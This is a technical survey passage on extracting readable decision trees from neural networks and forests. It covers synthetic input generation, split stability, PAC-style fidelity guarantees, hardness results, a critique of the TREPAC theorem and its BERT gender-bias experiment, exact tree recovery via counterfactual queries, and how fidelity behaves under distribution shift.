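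### How many inputs make a split repeatable

Readers of such a tree will also want to know whether the algorithm would choose the same tests if it ran again with new random inputs. Zhou and colleagues built their method around this question. They generate inputs by adding random noise to the continuous features of real examples and moving each discrete feature to a neighbouring category with a small probability. Because each synthetic patient starts as a copy of a real one, it keeps most of the links between features. If each of the five equal features flips with a probability of 2%, about 10% of synthetic patients are impossible, compared with 94% when TREPAN's global model draws each feature separately.

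At a node further down the tree, the method adds noise only to the training examples that reached that node and checks that the resulting inputs still pass the tests on the path to it. As in TREPAN, the candidate thresholds come from the real examples, which keeps the list of tests short and the same in every run.

To compare two candidate tests, the method labels n synthetic inputs and calculates the Gini index that each test would leave. Let Δ be the difference between these two values, and let σ² be the estimated variance that one input contributes to that difference. In a second, independent sample of n inputs, the difference would vary around Δ with variance 2σ²/n. The factor of two appears because chance affects both samples. The method accepts the leading test only if

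$$|\Delta| > z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}}$$

where z_α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. This keeps the estimated chance that a second sample would favour the rival below α.

If the leading test fails, the result indicates how many inputs to try next. Suppose that the estimated chance of a reversal is p after n inputs. The new sample size is

$$n' = n\left(\frac{z_\alpha}{z_p}\right)^2$$

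With α at 10%, the level that Zhou and colleagues used in their simulation, and a first sample of 1,000, the formula gives:

| Chance of a reversal after 1,000 inputs | Inputs needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6,000 |
| 40% | 26,000 |
| 45% | 104,000 |
| 48% | 653,000 |

Halving the difference between two tests quadruples the number of inputs needed. When there are many rival tests, the method adds up their chances of a reversal, so ten rivals with a 2% chance each would exceed the 10% limit. If two tests are tied, no sample is large enough. Zhou and colleagues therefore cap the number of inputs, and at the cap the method picks whichever test is ahead.

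This explains why, in their simulation, all 100 trees had the same structure only when the method could draw up to a million inputs per node. By comparison, Bastani and colleagues drew 20,000 inputs in their largest stability test on the diabetes forest. On average, 67% of corresponding nodes in two extracted trees had the same feature and threshold, up from 52% with 2,000 inputs. With born-again trees, the figure rose only from 22% to 25%, because most of the extra inputs never reached the deeper nodes.

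### Why a stable tree may not be a faithful one

The five equal features show that a tree can be faithful without being stable. A tree that tests x1 and a tree that tests x3 classify every real patient identically, so they have the same fidelity on those patients. But a doctor would conclude from the first tree that the network relies on one department's record, and from the second that it relies on another's. Conversely, a tree with a single leaf can be perfectly stable but agree with the network only half the time.

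Drawing a billion inputs from TREPAN's global model at every node would very probably make the tree stable, but it would still contain tests that separate patients who could not exist. The method of Zhou and colleagues has a similar limit deep in the tree. If eight patients reach a node, 500,000 inputs drawn around them can show which test best separates those inputs, but not what a ninth patient would look like.

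Their stability results also assume a fixed forest. A forest trained on different patients might lead to a different tree, and Zhou and colleagues left this to future work. They did account for the forest's variability when deciding when to stop splitting. At each node, they test whether the forest's predictions differ by more than chance in its training data would explain. In a simulation with one true split, 497 of 500 trees passed the test at the root, and none passed it again further down. A tree stopped by this test may copy the forest less closely, because it ignores differences that are probably noise.

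For some uses, a stable structure is valuable even if fidelity is not especially high. Zhou and colleagues derived a screening tool from the 88-question depression questionnaire. Each person answers at most five questions, and the result agrees with the original procedure 90% of the time. A clinic that prints such a tool will not want its questions to depend on a random seed.

### Generative networks and single trees

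A generative adversarial network, or GAN, can learn more complicated relationships between features than a mixture with independent features in each cluster. It consists of two neural networks trained against each other, a generator that turns random numbers into synthetic inputs and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real ones. In *Teacher-Student Compression with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), Liu, Fusi and Mackey used a GAN to compress a random forest of 500 trees into one or a few trees. They generated nine synthetic inputs for each real one and labelled them with the forest's predicted probabilities.

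The table shows single trees on two datasets. In Evergreen, the task is to predict which web pages will stay of interest, and in Higgs, to recognise collisions that produced a Higgs boson. The Evergreen scores are AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The Higgs scores are accuracy:

| Training data for the tree | Evergreen | Higgs, 100,000 examples |
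|---|---|---|
| Real inputs, true labels | 0.731 | 62.1% |
| Real inputs, forest's labels | 0.856 | 62.7% |
| GAN inputs, forest's labels | 0.882 | 69.6% |
| MUNGE inputs, forest's labels | 0.879 | 69.5% |

On Evergreen, the forest scored 0.889. Relabelling accounted for most of the tree's improvement there but very little of it on Higgs. This may be partly because the two datasets were scored with different measures. The forest's labels are probabilities, and a tree that learns from probabilities can rank examples better even if it classifies few more correctly.

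On Higgs, the forest had also largely memorised its training examples. With the default settings that Liu and colleagues used, each example helps to train about 63% of the trees, and those trees reproduce its true label. If the other trees are right 62% of the time, the forest gives the true label an average probability of about 86%. Its labels for the training inputs are then close to the original ones and contain little information about how it classifies new inputs. Part of the gain from synthetic inputs may therefore come simply from querying the forest away from its training data. Unseen real inputs would have the same benefit, but the comparison did not include any.

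The GAN did about as well as the much simpler MUNGE. With only 1,000 Higgs examples, the single tree scored 59.0% with the GAN and 60.3% with MUNGE. Liu and colleagues gave MUNGE an unfair advantage by choosing its settings to maximise its score on the test data, but there is still no indication in the results that a more complex generator was worth using for these trees.

They also don't show that such trees would be good surrogates for people to read. The scores measure accuracy against the true labels, and the student trees were about as deep as those in the forest, which is far too deep for anyone to follow. Liu and colleagues generated all the inputs in advance, which worked because there were so many. After ten even splits, 900,000 inputs still leave almost 900 per node. With a small table, nine inputs per real example would soon run out.

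In a separate experiment with images, they trained the generator further, solely to produce pictures that were easy to classify. These pictures looked less realistic, and a student network learned less from them. The genetic search for prototypes carries the same risk.

### Copulas, diffusion models and language models

These experiments date from 2006 to 2020, and generators for tabular data have improved since. None of the studies above grew surrogate trees on data generated by copulas, diffusion models or language models, so their results do not show how much a newer generator would add. Wang and Johansson's results with CART suggest that relabelled real inputs are still a hard baseline to beat.

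A Gaussian copula keeps each feature's marginal distribution and adds a model of how the features vary together. It converts every value to its rank, turns the ranks into values on a bell curve, and estimates the correlations between them. To generate an input, it draws correlated normal values and converts them back. For continuous features, the conversion preserves order, so a test such as "cholesterol above 240" remains a simple limit, and the conditions on a tree path become limits on a multivariate normal distribution, for which sampling methods exist. But a Gaussian copula can miss relationships that change direction. If a measurement is high in the youngest and oldest patients and low in between, its correlation with age may be close to zero, and the copula will treat the two as nearly independent. A mixture model could capture this relationship by giving each age group its own cluster.

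A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, producing all the features together. It could learn relationships that a copula misses. However, ensuring that every sample meets a set of inequalities exactly usually requires discarding the samples that don't, which takes a lot of computation at rarely reached nodes.

Language models can write a row of a table as text, one feature after another. A path that fixes a few values is easy, because the model can start from those values and fill in the rest. Ranges are harder. Suppose a path requires an age above 60 and a blood pressure above 140. Among patients over 60, half are over 70, and blood pressure is above 140 in 60% of those over 70 and 20% of the others. Patients over 70 should make up 75% of the inputs at the node. If an algorithm first draws an age above 60 and then a blood pressure above 140 for that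 age, patients over 70 make up only 50%. The algorithm can correct this by keeping each draw with a probability proportional to how common blood pressure above 140 is at the age drawn.

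## Guarantees: what sampling from a fitted distribution can and cannot promise

Every generator described so far leaves some gap between its synthetic inputs and real ones. Learning theory can be used to calculate how much fidelity a tree can lose because of this gap, and how many inputs the tree needs before any fidelity can be guaranteed.

### PAC learning with fidelity in place of accuracy

The usual starting point for such guarantees is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner receives random inputs from a distribution D, each with its correct label, and returns a rule for labelling new ones. Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that D can be any distribution and the learner need not know it, but the test inputs must come from the same D as the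 training inputs.

For a surrogate tree, the correct label is the network's answer, so accuracy in this framework becomes fidelity. A PAC guarantee says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$F_D \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

The ε allows for rare inputs that the sample missed, and the δ allows for the small chance that the whole sample was unrepresentative.

Let H be the finite set of trees that the algorithm could return. If a tree disagrees with the network on more than a share ε of inputs, the chance that it agrees on all of m independent draws is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such trees, so the chance that any of them passes is at most |H|e^(−εm). This is no more than δ when

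$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

A decision tree with 15 single-feature tests on 64 yes-or-no features can have any of 9,694,845 shapes, with 64 features to choose from at each test and two possible labels for each of the 16 leaves. That makes about 8 × 10³⁸ possible trees, but the natural logarithm of that number is only 89.6. For 95% fidelity with 95% confidence, the bound is (89.6 + 3.0)/0.05, or about 1,850 inputs.

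This bound applies only to a tree that agrees with the network on every input in the sample, and a readable tree rarely does. If the tree may make mistakes, one can instead ask for a sample in which every tree's measured fidelity is within ε of its true fidelity. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from its expected value, gives

$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

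or about 18,650 inputs in the same example. The tree with the highest measured fidelity is then nearly the best in H. Craven thought that this version, called agnostic PAC learning, suited extraction better because nobody knows in advance whether a small tree can match the network. But finding the best tree takes a lot of computation. An algorithm by Auer and colleagues does it for trees of fixed depth d, in time that grows like n^d m^(d−1) log m for n features. With 13 features and 10,000 inputs, leaving out the logarithm, that is 1.7 million steps at depth two and about 4 × 10²¹ at depth five.

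Although TREPAN does not search for the best tree, its fresh samples allow a simpler guarantee, because the inputs drawn for a node had no influence on the tests above it. A tree with 15 two-way tests has 31 nodes. With two classes and 10,000 fresh inputs per node, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that all 31 labels have a measured fidelity within 1.9 percentage points of the true value. The fidelity of the whole tree is an average over its leaves, weighted by the share of inputs that reach each one, so the same margin applies if those weights are known. The calculation assumes that every draw follows one global model exactly. Refitting the model at some nodes breaks this assumption, as does DrawInstance when the path contains an m-of-n test.

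### Craven's caveat

All these guarantees apply only to the distribution that supplied the inputs. TREPAN samples its inputs from a fitted model, which Craven considered a reasonable heuristic, but he noted in 1996 that the PAC guarantees then no longer hold for the real domain. Unlabelled real inputs are enough to restore them. The example above would need 1,850 patient records, without diagnoses.

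Checking a tree after it has been grown takes far fewer real inputs. If the tree agrees with the network on 59 fresh real inputs, its fidelity is at least 95% with 95% confidence, because a tree with lower fidelity would pass this check less than 5% of the time. The check covers a single tree, so the result does not depend on the number of trees in H or on the source of the inputs used to grow the tree. The heart-disease validation sets had 27 patients each, and perfect agreement on that many would guarantee a fidelity of only 89.5% at the same confidence level. Even this guarantee would hold only if the patients had not been used to choose the tree's size.

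### From synthetic inputs to real ones

Let P be the distribution of the real inputs and Q the distribution of the synthetic ones. For a given tree and network, let A be the set of inputs on which they disagree. The tree's infidelity (one minus its fidelity) is Q(A) on synthetic inputs and P(A) on real ones.

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of inputs:

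$$TV(P,Q) = \max_S |P(S) - Q(S)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|$$

Since A is one such set, the two fidelities can differ by at most this distance:

$$|F_P - F_Q| \le TV(P,Q)$$

Another bound comes from comparing the distributions input by input. If no input is more than r times as common in reality as among the synthetic inputs, then

$$1 - F_P = \sum_{x \in A} \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, q(x) \le r\,(1 - F_Q), \qquad r = \sup_x \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

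A tree can have much lower fidelity on real patients than on synthetic inputs, as the five hospital features that are always equal illustrate. Suppose the network outputs "on" only when all five are "yes", and the tree is a single leaf labelled "off". TREPAN's global model draws all 32 combinations of the features equally often, and the tree agrees with the network on 31 of them, so its fidelity on synthetic inputs is 96.9%. But half of all real patients have "yes" for all five features, so its fidelity on real patients is 50%. A guarantee of 95% fidelity on synthetic inputs would not rule this tree out.

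| Measure of the gap | Value here | Largest possible infidelity on real patients |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 15/16 | 1/32 + 15/16 = 96.9% |
| Largest ratio, r | 16 | 16 × 1/32 = 50% |

The ratio gives the exact answer in this case, while the total variation distance rules out almost nothing.

In principle, demanding higher fidelity on the synthetic inputs can offset a large ratio. Guaranteeing 95% fidelity on real patients when r is 16 requires the tree to disagree with the network on at most 0.31% of synthetic inputs, which raises the number of inputs needed from 1,850 in the earlier example to about 29,600. But ratios multiply across independent groups of linked features. With two groups of five equal features, r is 256, and with ten groups it is about 1.1 trillion. Drawing more inputs from the same model is then impractical, but a joint model that reproduces the links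 would bring r close to one.

The ratio is infinite if some real inputs never occur among the synthetic ones. This will happen in practice, because TREPAN never draws a discrete value that is missing from the training data. If 1% of patients have such a value, they can add at most one percentage point to the infidelity, and the ratio bound still applies to the other patients.

Both bounds describe the worst case. A tree can have low fidelity on synthetic inputs and still have high fidelity on real ones. When the network followed the majority of the five features, for example, testing x1 alone was enough to match it on every real patient. Neither bound can be calculated without knowing P, and if P were known, there would be no need for Q. The convergence theorem for trees grown from a Gaussian mixture has the same problem, because it covers only agreement on inputs drawn from the mixture.

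### What a learner can do with queries

TREPAN uses the oracle only to label inputs drawn at random, which is much like collecting random examples from Q. A learner with an oracle could also choose its inputs deliberately, which in some cases makes an enormous difference.

Kearns, in *Boosting Theory Towards Practice*, gives the example of a target that depends on the parity of two out of n features, so it is "on" when exactly one of them is true. When all inputs are equally likely, neither feature helps on its own, so C4.5 and CART may split on irrelevant features until they build a complete tree of depth n, which for 20 features has over a million leaves. With an oracle, 21 queries are enough to find the two relevant features, by querying any input and then flipping its features one at a time to see whether the answer changes.

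*Exact Learning via the Monotone Theory* (Bshouty, 1993) proved a general result of this kind. Its learner identifies a function of yes-or-no features exactly, in time polynomial in the number of features and the size of the smallest tree that computes the function. It uses both membership queries and equivalence queries. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete function and receives either a confirmation or an input on which the proposal is wrong. A network cannot answer an equivalence query directly, but Angluin had shown that the learner can test its proposal on random inputs instead. With ε and δ both at 5%, the first proposal must match the network on 74 random inputs and the tenth on 199. The result is again a PAC guarantee for the distribution that supplies these inputs, so they must come from D.

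Bshouty's abstract describes functions as "learnable as decision tree", but the learner outputs a formula with three alternating layers of "and" and "or", which may not be readable. The size of the tree determines only how long the learning takes. Craven noted that this time depends on the smallest tree that matches the network exactly, which may be huge even when a small tree comes close.

### Guarantees for greedy trees

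Kearns and Mansour (1996), in *On the Boosting Ability of Top-Down Decision Tree Learning Algorithms*, analysed algorithms that choose one test at a time, as C4.5, CART and TREPAN do. Their theorem assumes that for every distribution over the inputs, some available test predicts the target with an error of at most 1/2 − γ, which is slightly better than guessing. Parity of two features violates this assumption if each test looks at only one feature. The theorem uses random examples and no queries, allows continuous features, and does not require the target to be a small tree.

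Under the assumption, a greedy algorithm can reach any error ε, but the number of tests that suffices depends on how it measures impurity. If q is the share of "on" inputs at a node, the bounds are as follows, where c is a constant that may differ from row to row:

| Impurity measure | Tests that suffice |
|---|---|
| Gini index, as in CART | 2^(c/(γ²ε²)) |
| Entropy, as in C4.5 | (1/ε)^(c log(1/ε)/γ²) |
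| 2√(q(1 − q)), proposed by Kearns and Mansour | (1/ε)^(c/γ²) |

The ranking proved useful, since Kearns reports that the new measure gave small but statistically significant improvements over C4.5 in accuracy and tree size. But the bounds are far too large to be useful in practice. Kearns and Mansour prove the bound for the new measure with c = 32. Even if one test reproduces the network perfectly, so that γ is 1/2, the bound allows 20¹²⁸ tests, or about 10¹⁶⁶, for an error of 5%.

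They also show that a poor choice of tests can prevent any algorithm from finding a small, accurate tree. If the target is the majority vote of n features, a tree of single-feature tests must be exponentially large in n to have an error below 25% on uniform inputs. A single m-of-n test reproduces this target exactly, which is a theoretical argument for TREPAN's more complicated tests.

A newer result, *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (Moakhar, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), covers the kind of distribution that TREPAN's global model produces. The features are yes-or-no and independent, but each can have its own frequency. The algorithm splits on the feature with the most influence, which is the probability that redrawing that feature alone changes the target's answer. It expands the leaf with the highest product of reach and influence, a rule similar to TREPAN's. In the parity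 example, each relevant feature has an influence of 1/2 and the others have none, so the algorithm finds the right tree immediately.

The theorem assumes that some tree with maximum depth D and average depth Δ computes the target exactly. The greedy tree then has at most

$$\max\left(\left(\frac{e\,\Delta}{\varepsilon D}\right)^{\Delta D},\; e^{\Delta D}\right)$$

leaves. For a complete tree with eight leaves and an error of 5%, this comes to about 4 × 10¹⁵. The formula is informative about how size grows, but no help in setting a size limit. The error is also measured on independent features, so the single-leaf tree in the hospital example would still count as 96.9% faithful.

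### Why finding the smallest tree is hard

A tree meant for people to read must be small as well as faithful. *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) proved that in general no efficient algorithm can guarantee both, unless every problem in the class NP has an efficient randomised algorithm, which most researchers doubt.

In their setting, a tree with s leaves computes the target exactly, where s grows in proportion to n, the number of yes-or-no features. The learner can query any input and also receives random examples from an arbitrary distribution D. It must return a tree with at most s leaves whose error on D is below some fixed constant. The result holds even if the learner receives full descriptions of the target and D, so reading the network's weights would not remove the difficulty in the worst case.

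The proof converts a graph into a function with one feature per vertex. The function outputs 1 only if the input marks exactly the two ends of an edge. A padded version of this function has a small tree if a small set of vertices touches every edge, and otherwise needs a larger tree. Finding such a set is a well-known hard problem, so finding the smallest tree must be hard too.

*Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) proves that the problem remains NP-hard even if the tree may have twice as many leaves as necessary, or any other constant multiple. Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's 1989 algorithm runs in time n^(O(log s)), but the size of its tree can also reach n^(O(log s)). These results do not contradict Bshouty's theorem, because his learner does not have to return a tree.

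The difficulty of finding a small tree depends heavily on the input distribution. When all inputs are equally likely, an algorithm by Blanc, Lange, Qiao and Tan finds small trees from queries in almost polynomial time. Sampling features independently may therefore make a tree easier to find but its fidelity less relevant to real inputs. Hardness results concern the worst case as n grows, so they do not show that a good 15-test tree is hard to find for any particular network.

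*Approximate Optimal Active Learning of Decision Trees* (2025) makes the stronger assumption that the target network is equivalent to a tree of known depth, and chooses queries to eliminate candidate trees until one remains. For ten yes-or-no features and complete trees of depth two, there are 10³ × 2⁴ = 16,000 candidates. If every answer eliminated half of them, 14 queries would suffice, compared with 254 random inputs under the PAC bound for 95% fidelity. However, some candidates compute the same function with their tests in a different order, so no query can distinguish them. If the network is not equivalent to a tree of that depth, its answers may eliminate every candidate.

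In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) gives the learner the whole network, including its weights, so only the input distribution is unknown. If every network in the class can be copied arbitrarily well by some tree, the learner needs a number of inputs proportional to ln(1/δ)/ε, regardless of how many trees there are. This result does not come with an efficient algorithm, but he gives one for networks that compute a small tree internally and represent each of its paths as a weighted sum of their units' activations. Some networks trained on data from a decision tree met this condition closely enough for him to extract the tree. TREPAN could not use this method because it has access only to the network's outputs.

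### TREPAC and a flaw in its theorem

With TREPAC, Ozaki and colleagues tried to give a TREPAN-like method a PAC guarantee. The algorithm grows the whole tree from one labelled sample of m inputs, splitting nodes by entropy, and stops when the tree makes at most k mistakes on the sample, reaches a size limit or has no more nodes to expand. The guarantee applies only if the tree makes at most k mistakes on the sample, and only to the distribution the sample came from. Ozaki and colleagues leave a version that draws new inputs at each node, as TREPAN does, to future work.

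Their Theorem 8 states how large the sample must be:

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left[\ln\frac{|H|(k+1)\,\varepsilon^{1-k}}{\delta} + k\right] + k$$

The proof contains two errors, both of which make the required sample too small. It sums over the possible numbers of mistakes, j = 0 to k, and replaces each ε^j by ε. This is invalid for j = 0, because ε⁰ is 1, which is larger than ε. Later, the proof requires m to exceed an expression that contains ln m. It replaces the m in that expression by k/ε, the smallest value allowed, which lowers the requirement, although the proof requires an upper bound on the expression.

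The theorem is false as stated. Suppose the inputs fall into 99 equally likely blocks and the network always answers "off". Let H contain the correct rule and 99 wrong ones, each of which answers "on" only in its own block. Every wrong rule has an error of 1/99, slightly more than 1%. For ε = 1%, δ = 5% and k = 0, the theorem requires 300 inputs. But 300 draws miss 4.7 blocks on average, and the wrong rule for a missed block passes because it makes no mistakes on the sample. At least one wrong rule passes more than 99% of the time, while the theorem allows at most 5%. The standard bound requires 761 inputs, which is enough. With one permitted mistake, the theorem requires 931 inputs, and at least one wrong rule still passes about 8% of the time.

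A correct version keeps the exact binomial probability and requires that

$$|H| \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j}\varepsilon^j(1-\varepsilon)^{m-j} \le \delta$$

### The gender-bias experiment

Ozaki and colleagues applied TREPAC to four language models from the BERT family, which predict missing words. Each input was a sentence stating when and where a person was born and the person's occupation, with a blank in place of the pronoun. The oracle's answer was whichever of "she" or "he" the model rated more likely. Five birth periods, nine locations and eight occupations give 360 sentences, encoded as 22 yes-or-no features.

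They set ε to 20% and δ to 10%, intending to guarantee 80% fidelity with 90% confidence. For trees with three tests and no mistakes, they used 124 sentences. The exact formula requires 119, so the flaw did no harm there, or in their other samples for trees with up to ten tests. The samples for 18 tests are less secure because they estimated the number of trees with n tests as n²², and counting the possible shapes and features gives a larger number when n is 18. With that count, a tree without mistakes needs at least 350 sentences, but they used 321.

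With so few possible sentences, they could also measure fidelity on all 360. These are averages over ten runs, with ten tests, up to ten permitted mistakes and 409 sampled sentences:

| Language model | Disagreement on the sample | Disagreement on all 360 | Fidelity on all 360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 2.0% | 5.6% | 94.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 1.3% | 2.7% | 97.3% |
| BERT-base | 2.2% | 4.0% | 96.0% |
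| BERT-large | 0.2% | 0.9% | 99.1% |

The trees were much more faithful than promised. Occupation mattered most. Half of the most frequent rules predicted "she" for nurses, and most of the rest predicted "he" for industrialists, footballers and boxers.

But the sample of 409 draws was larger than the whole set of 360 sentences. Labelling each sentence once would have taken fewer queries and measured fidelity exactly, with no need for a guarantee. Ozaki and colleagues do not state the distribution of their draws. If every sentence was equally likely, 409 draws would have covered about 68% of them. On that assumption, the figures for RoBERTa-base imply a fidelity of roughly 87% on the sentences that were not drawn.

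Independent sampling can also easily produce invalid inputs under this encoding. If an algorithm drew birth period, location and occupation separately, every draw would be one of the 360 sentences. If it instead drew each of the 22 yes-or-no features independently, at its frequency in the 360 sentences, only 6% of its draws would have exactly one birth period, one location and one occupation.

### Recovering a tree exactly

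The choice of distribution no longer matters if the surrogate matches its target on every input. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) achieve this for targets that are themselves decision trees or forests. They study the risk that a customer of a commercial prediction service will copy its model.

Their algorithm needs a more powerful oracle than TREPAN's. Given an input and a box-shaped region around it, the oracle returns the closest input in the region that the target puts in a different class. This is called a counterfactual explanation, and some services provide such explanations to justify their decisions. The algorithm starts with the whole input space:

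1. Query the centre of the region.
2. If the oracle finds a counterfactual, split the region at each value that differs from the centre, and repeat the procedure for the new regions.
3. If there is no counterfactual, the whole region has one class, so make it a leaf.

In an example with two features between 0 and 1, the centre is (0.5, 0.5) and the counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4). The algorithm therefore splits the second feature at 0.4. It later splits the first feature at 0.7, and continues until no region contains two classes. The set of disagreements is then empty, so fidelity is 100% on P, Q and any other distribution.

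This certainty can require many queries. If the target uses s_i different thresholds on feature i, the worst case that Khouna and colleagues derive simplifies to

$$2\prod_i (s_i + 1) - 1$$

For three features with four thresholds each, that is 249 queries. For thirteen features with two thresholds each, it is about 3.2 million.

Ordinary labels could not provide the same certainty. If the target's output differs only in a tiny box that one random input in a billion would hit, random queries will almost certainly miss the box, but the counterfactual oracle will find it. The method also requires the target's boundaries to be parallel to the axes. A neural network's boundary can slope, and any box that a sloping boundary crosses, however small, contains both classes. The algorithm would keep splitting such boxes forever, and stopping it early would again leave a tree whose fidelity depends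 on where the inputs fall.

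## 2018 to 2026: do synthetic inputs keep a tree faithful when the data shift?

A readable tree will usually disagree with its network on some inputs, and a shift in the data can make those inputs more common. Synthetic inputs might help because the network can label inputs that the training data lack, but how much they help depends on how the data shift.

### Three kinds of shift

Take a tree built on independent draws, like those from TREPAN's global model. The mildest shift changes only how often familiar inputs occur. Suppose the inputs fall into groups, the tree's fidelity within group g is F_g, and the group's share after the shift is w'_g. If nothing changes inside the groups, the new fidelity is

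$$F' = \sum_g w'_g F_g$$

Synthetic inputs can supply more examples from groups that are rare in training, but TREPAN uses the training frequencies to decide where to grow the tree. It scores each leaf by multiplying the share of examples that reach it by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. If 5% of training patients are over 70, a leaf that holds them with 60% fidelity scores 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02. In a hospital where 40% of patients are over 70, the same leaf would score 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16, but by then the tree has stopped growing. Anyone who knows the new share of patients over 70 can calculate the new score from held-out data.

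A shift can also bring new combinations of familiar values. Two departments' records may always match in one hospital but sometimes disagree in another. Training data from the first hospital contain no patients whose records disagree, but drawing each feature independently can produce any combination of familiar values, so the oracle can label some that the training data lack.

This coverage can be very sparse, because independent draws remove every dependence between features, while a real shift may remove only one. Suppose a patient's record contains ten pairs of yes-or-no features. The two features in a pair are always equal, and each pair is "yes" for half of all patients. In a new hospital, the features in one pair can differ, but those in the other nine are still always equal. Only 1 independent draw in 512 has equal values in all nine of those pairs, so about 20 of 10,000 synthetic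 patients could have come from the new hospital.

Independent draws produce almost no values far outside the training range. TREPAN never draws a discrete value that is absent from the training data, and its kernel estimates extend the range of a continuous feature only slightly. With 273 values spread evenly between 0 and 1, only 0.12% of draws exceed 1.1, and fewer than 1 in 100,000 exceed 1.2. The tree's thresholds also lie between training values, so its answer stays the same beyond the training range even if the network's changes. Suppose cholesterol in the training data goes up to 350 and the network outputs "disease" only between 240 and 400. A tree that tests only whether cholesterol exceeds 240 matches the network on every training patient but disagrees with it on everyone above 400.

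Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, gives an extreme example from a game in which an agent must get through a locked door. Decision trees that tested the agent's absolute position matched the other surrogates on the 8 × 8 training grid but earned no reward on 6 × 6 and 16 × 16 grids. Nine rules about objects and their relations earned 0.947 and 0.988 on those grids, close to the maximum of 1. Only the 16 × 16 grid has positions outside the training range, so range alone cannot explain the failure. The experiment measures reward rather than fidelity, and it compares ways of describing the grid, not sources of inputs.

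### When the same inputs help and hurt

Synthetic inputs can sometimes cover new combinations of feature values without reducing a tree's fidelity on the original data. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) describes two perfectly correlated features, x1 and x2, a model that outputs "on" when x2 is at least 0, and a surrogate that tests x1 instead. The surrogate has perfect fidelity until a shift makes the features independent. If each feature is positive half the time, fidelity then falls to 50%. Sampling the features independently would have shown that only x2 matters, and a tree that tests x2 is just as faithful on the original data.

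The cost appears when a small tree has no room for everything the network does. Suppose that three hospital departments record the same fact about each patient as x1, x2 and x3, and that x4 records chest pain. Each fact is true of half the patients, independently of the other. The network outputs "on" when

$$4x_1 - 2x_2 - 2x_3 + x_4 > 0.5$$

For real patients, the first three terms cancel, so the output simply follows x4. If the three records disagree, x1 alone decides the output.

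Now limit the tree to a single test. Grown from real patients, it tests x4 and matches the network perfectly. In independent draws, however, the records disagree three quarters of the time. Testing x1 then gains 0.456 bits and testing x4 only 0.046, so the tree tests x1. In the table, the patients with disagreeing records are spread evenly over the six possible combinations:

| Patients whose records disagree | Fidelity of the tree from real inputs (tests x4) | Fidelity of the tree from independent draws (tests x1) |
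|---|---|---|
| None (held-out data) | 100% | 50% |
| 25% | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 75% (the records are independent) | 62.5% | 87.5% |

The off-support inputs lower fidelity by 50 points on held-out data but raise it by 25 points when the records become independent. The total variation bound allows each tree's fidelity to change by as much as the share of disagreeing records, and here it changes by half that. With a limit of seven tests, the trade-off disappears because a tree of that size can match this network on every input. Even then, the algorithm would add the other six tests only because of the synthetic inputs, since x4 alone accounts for every real patient.

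### The dispute over off-support labels

Researchers who explain single predictions have argued for years over whether to use off-support inputs, and the same question arises for surrogate trees. Many of these researchers use Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features and often require the model's output for inputs that combine feature values from different examples. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes a choice between explanations "true to the model" and "true to the data", a distinction it credits to Chen and colleagues.

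On one view, the label that a network gives an impossible patient is still a fact about the network, and a tree that stands in for the network has to reproduce it. Otherwise the tree may name the wrong feature, as the surrogate that tested x1 did. Such facts also matter when people read a tree to find problems in the network. Lakkaraju and colleagues recall a case in which experts reading a model found that it treated asthma as a sign that a patient was unlikely to die of pneumonia. If asthma patients did better only because hospitals treated them more intensively, the pattern would disappear wherever the treatment changed. A surrogate that is faithful only on the original patients could test a correlated feature instead of asthma, which would hide the model's reliance on asthma. Inputs that never occurred in training also turn up later, for instance when a sensor breaks or a clinic changes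 its forms.

The opposing view is that labels for synthetic inputs outside the region covered by the training data reflect arbitrary extrapolation. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) examined permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the examples and measures how much worse the model predicts. Shuffling draws that feature independently of the others, as TREPAN does with every feature. In a simulation where the true response depended on only one of two correlated features, a random forest reproduced this dependence only in the region covered by the training data. Neural networks varied more in their extrapolations.

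The hospital network shows why such variation matters. If the signs of its three large weights are reversed, the output still follows x4 for every real patient, but it is the opposite of the original network's output whenever the records disagree. No training data from this hospital can distinguish the two networks, so which one the hospital gets depends on chance during training. Yet a one-test tree grown from independent draws would reflect that chance outcome and omit chest pain, the only input that matters for the hospital's patients.

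*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) states the objection geometrically. If d hidden variables generate n features, the data satisfy n − d constraints, which spliced inputs generally break. The hospital's four features come from two facts, so they satisfy two constraints, x1 = x2 and x2 = x3. Only a quarter of independent draws satisfy both. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives more obvious examples of impossible inputs, such as retired children and people who finished school before they were born.

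A model can behave differently on synthetic inputs than on real ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls a model's behaviour on inputs far from its training data "extrapolation, not interpretation" and recommends keeping synthetic inputs realistic. It adds that this requires a second model, which also needs validation.

A surrogate that matches a model on every input may need to be much larger than one that performs about as well on test data. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) converts forests into exactly equivalent single trees. Pruning made these trees much smaller and changed their performance on test data only marginally. *NN2Rules* (2022) turns a network into a list of rules with 100% fidelity. A subset of the rules no longer matches the network on every input, but on most datasets it was still more faithful than an ordinary decision tree or TREPAN.

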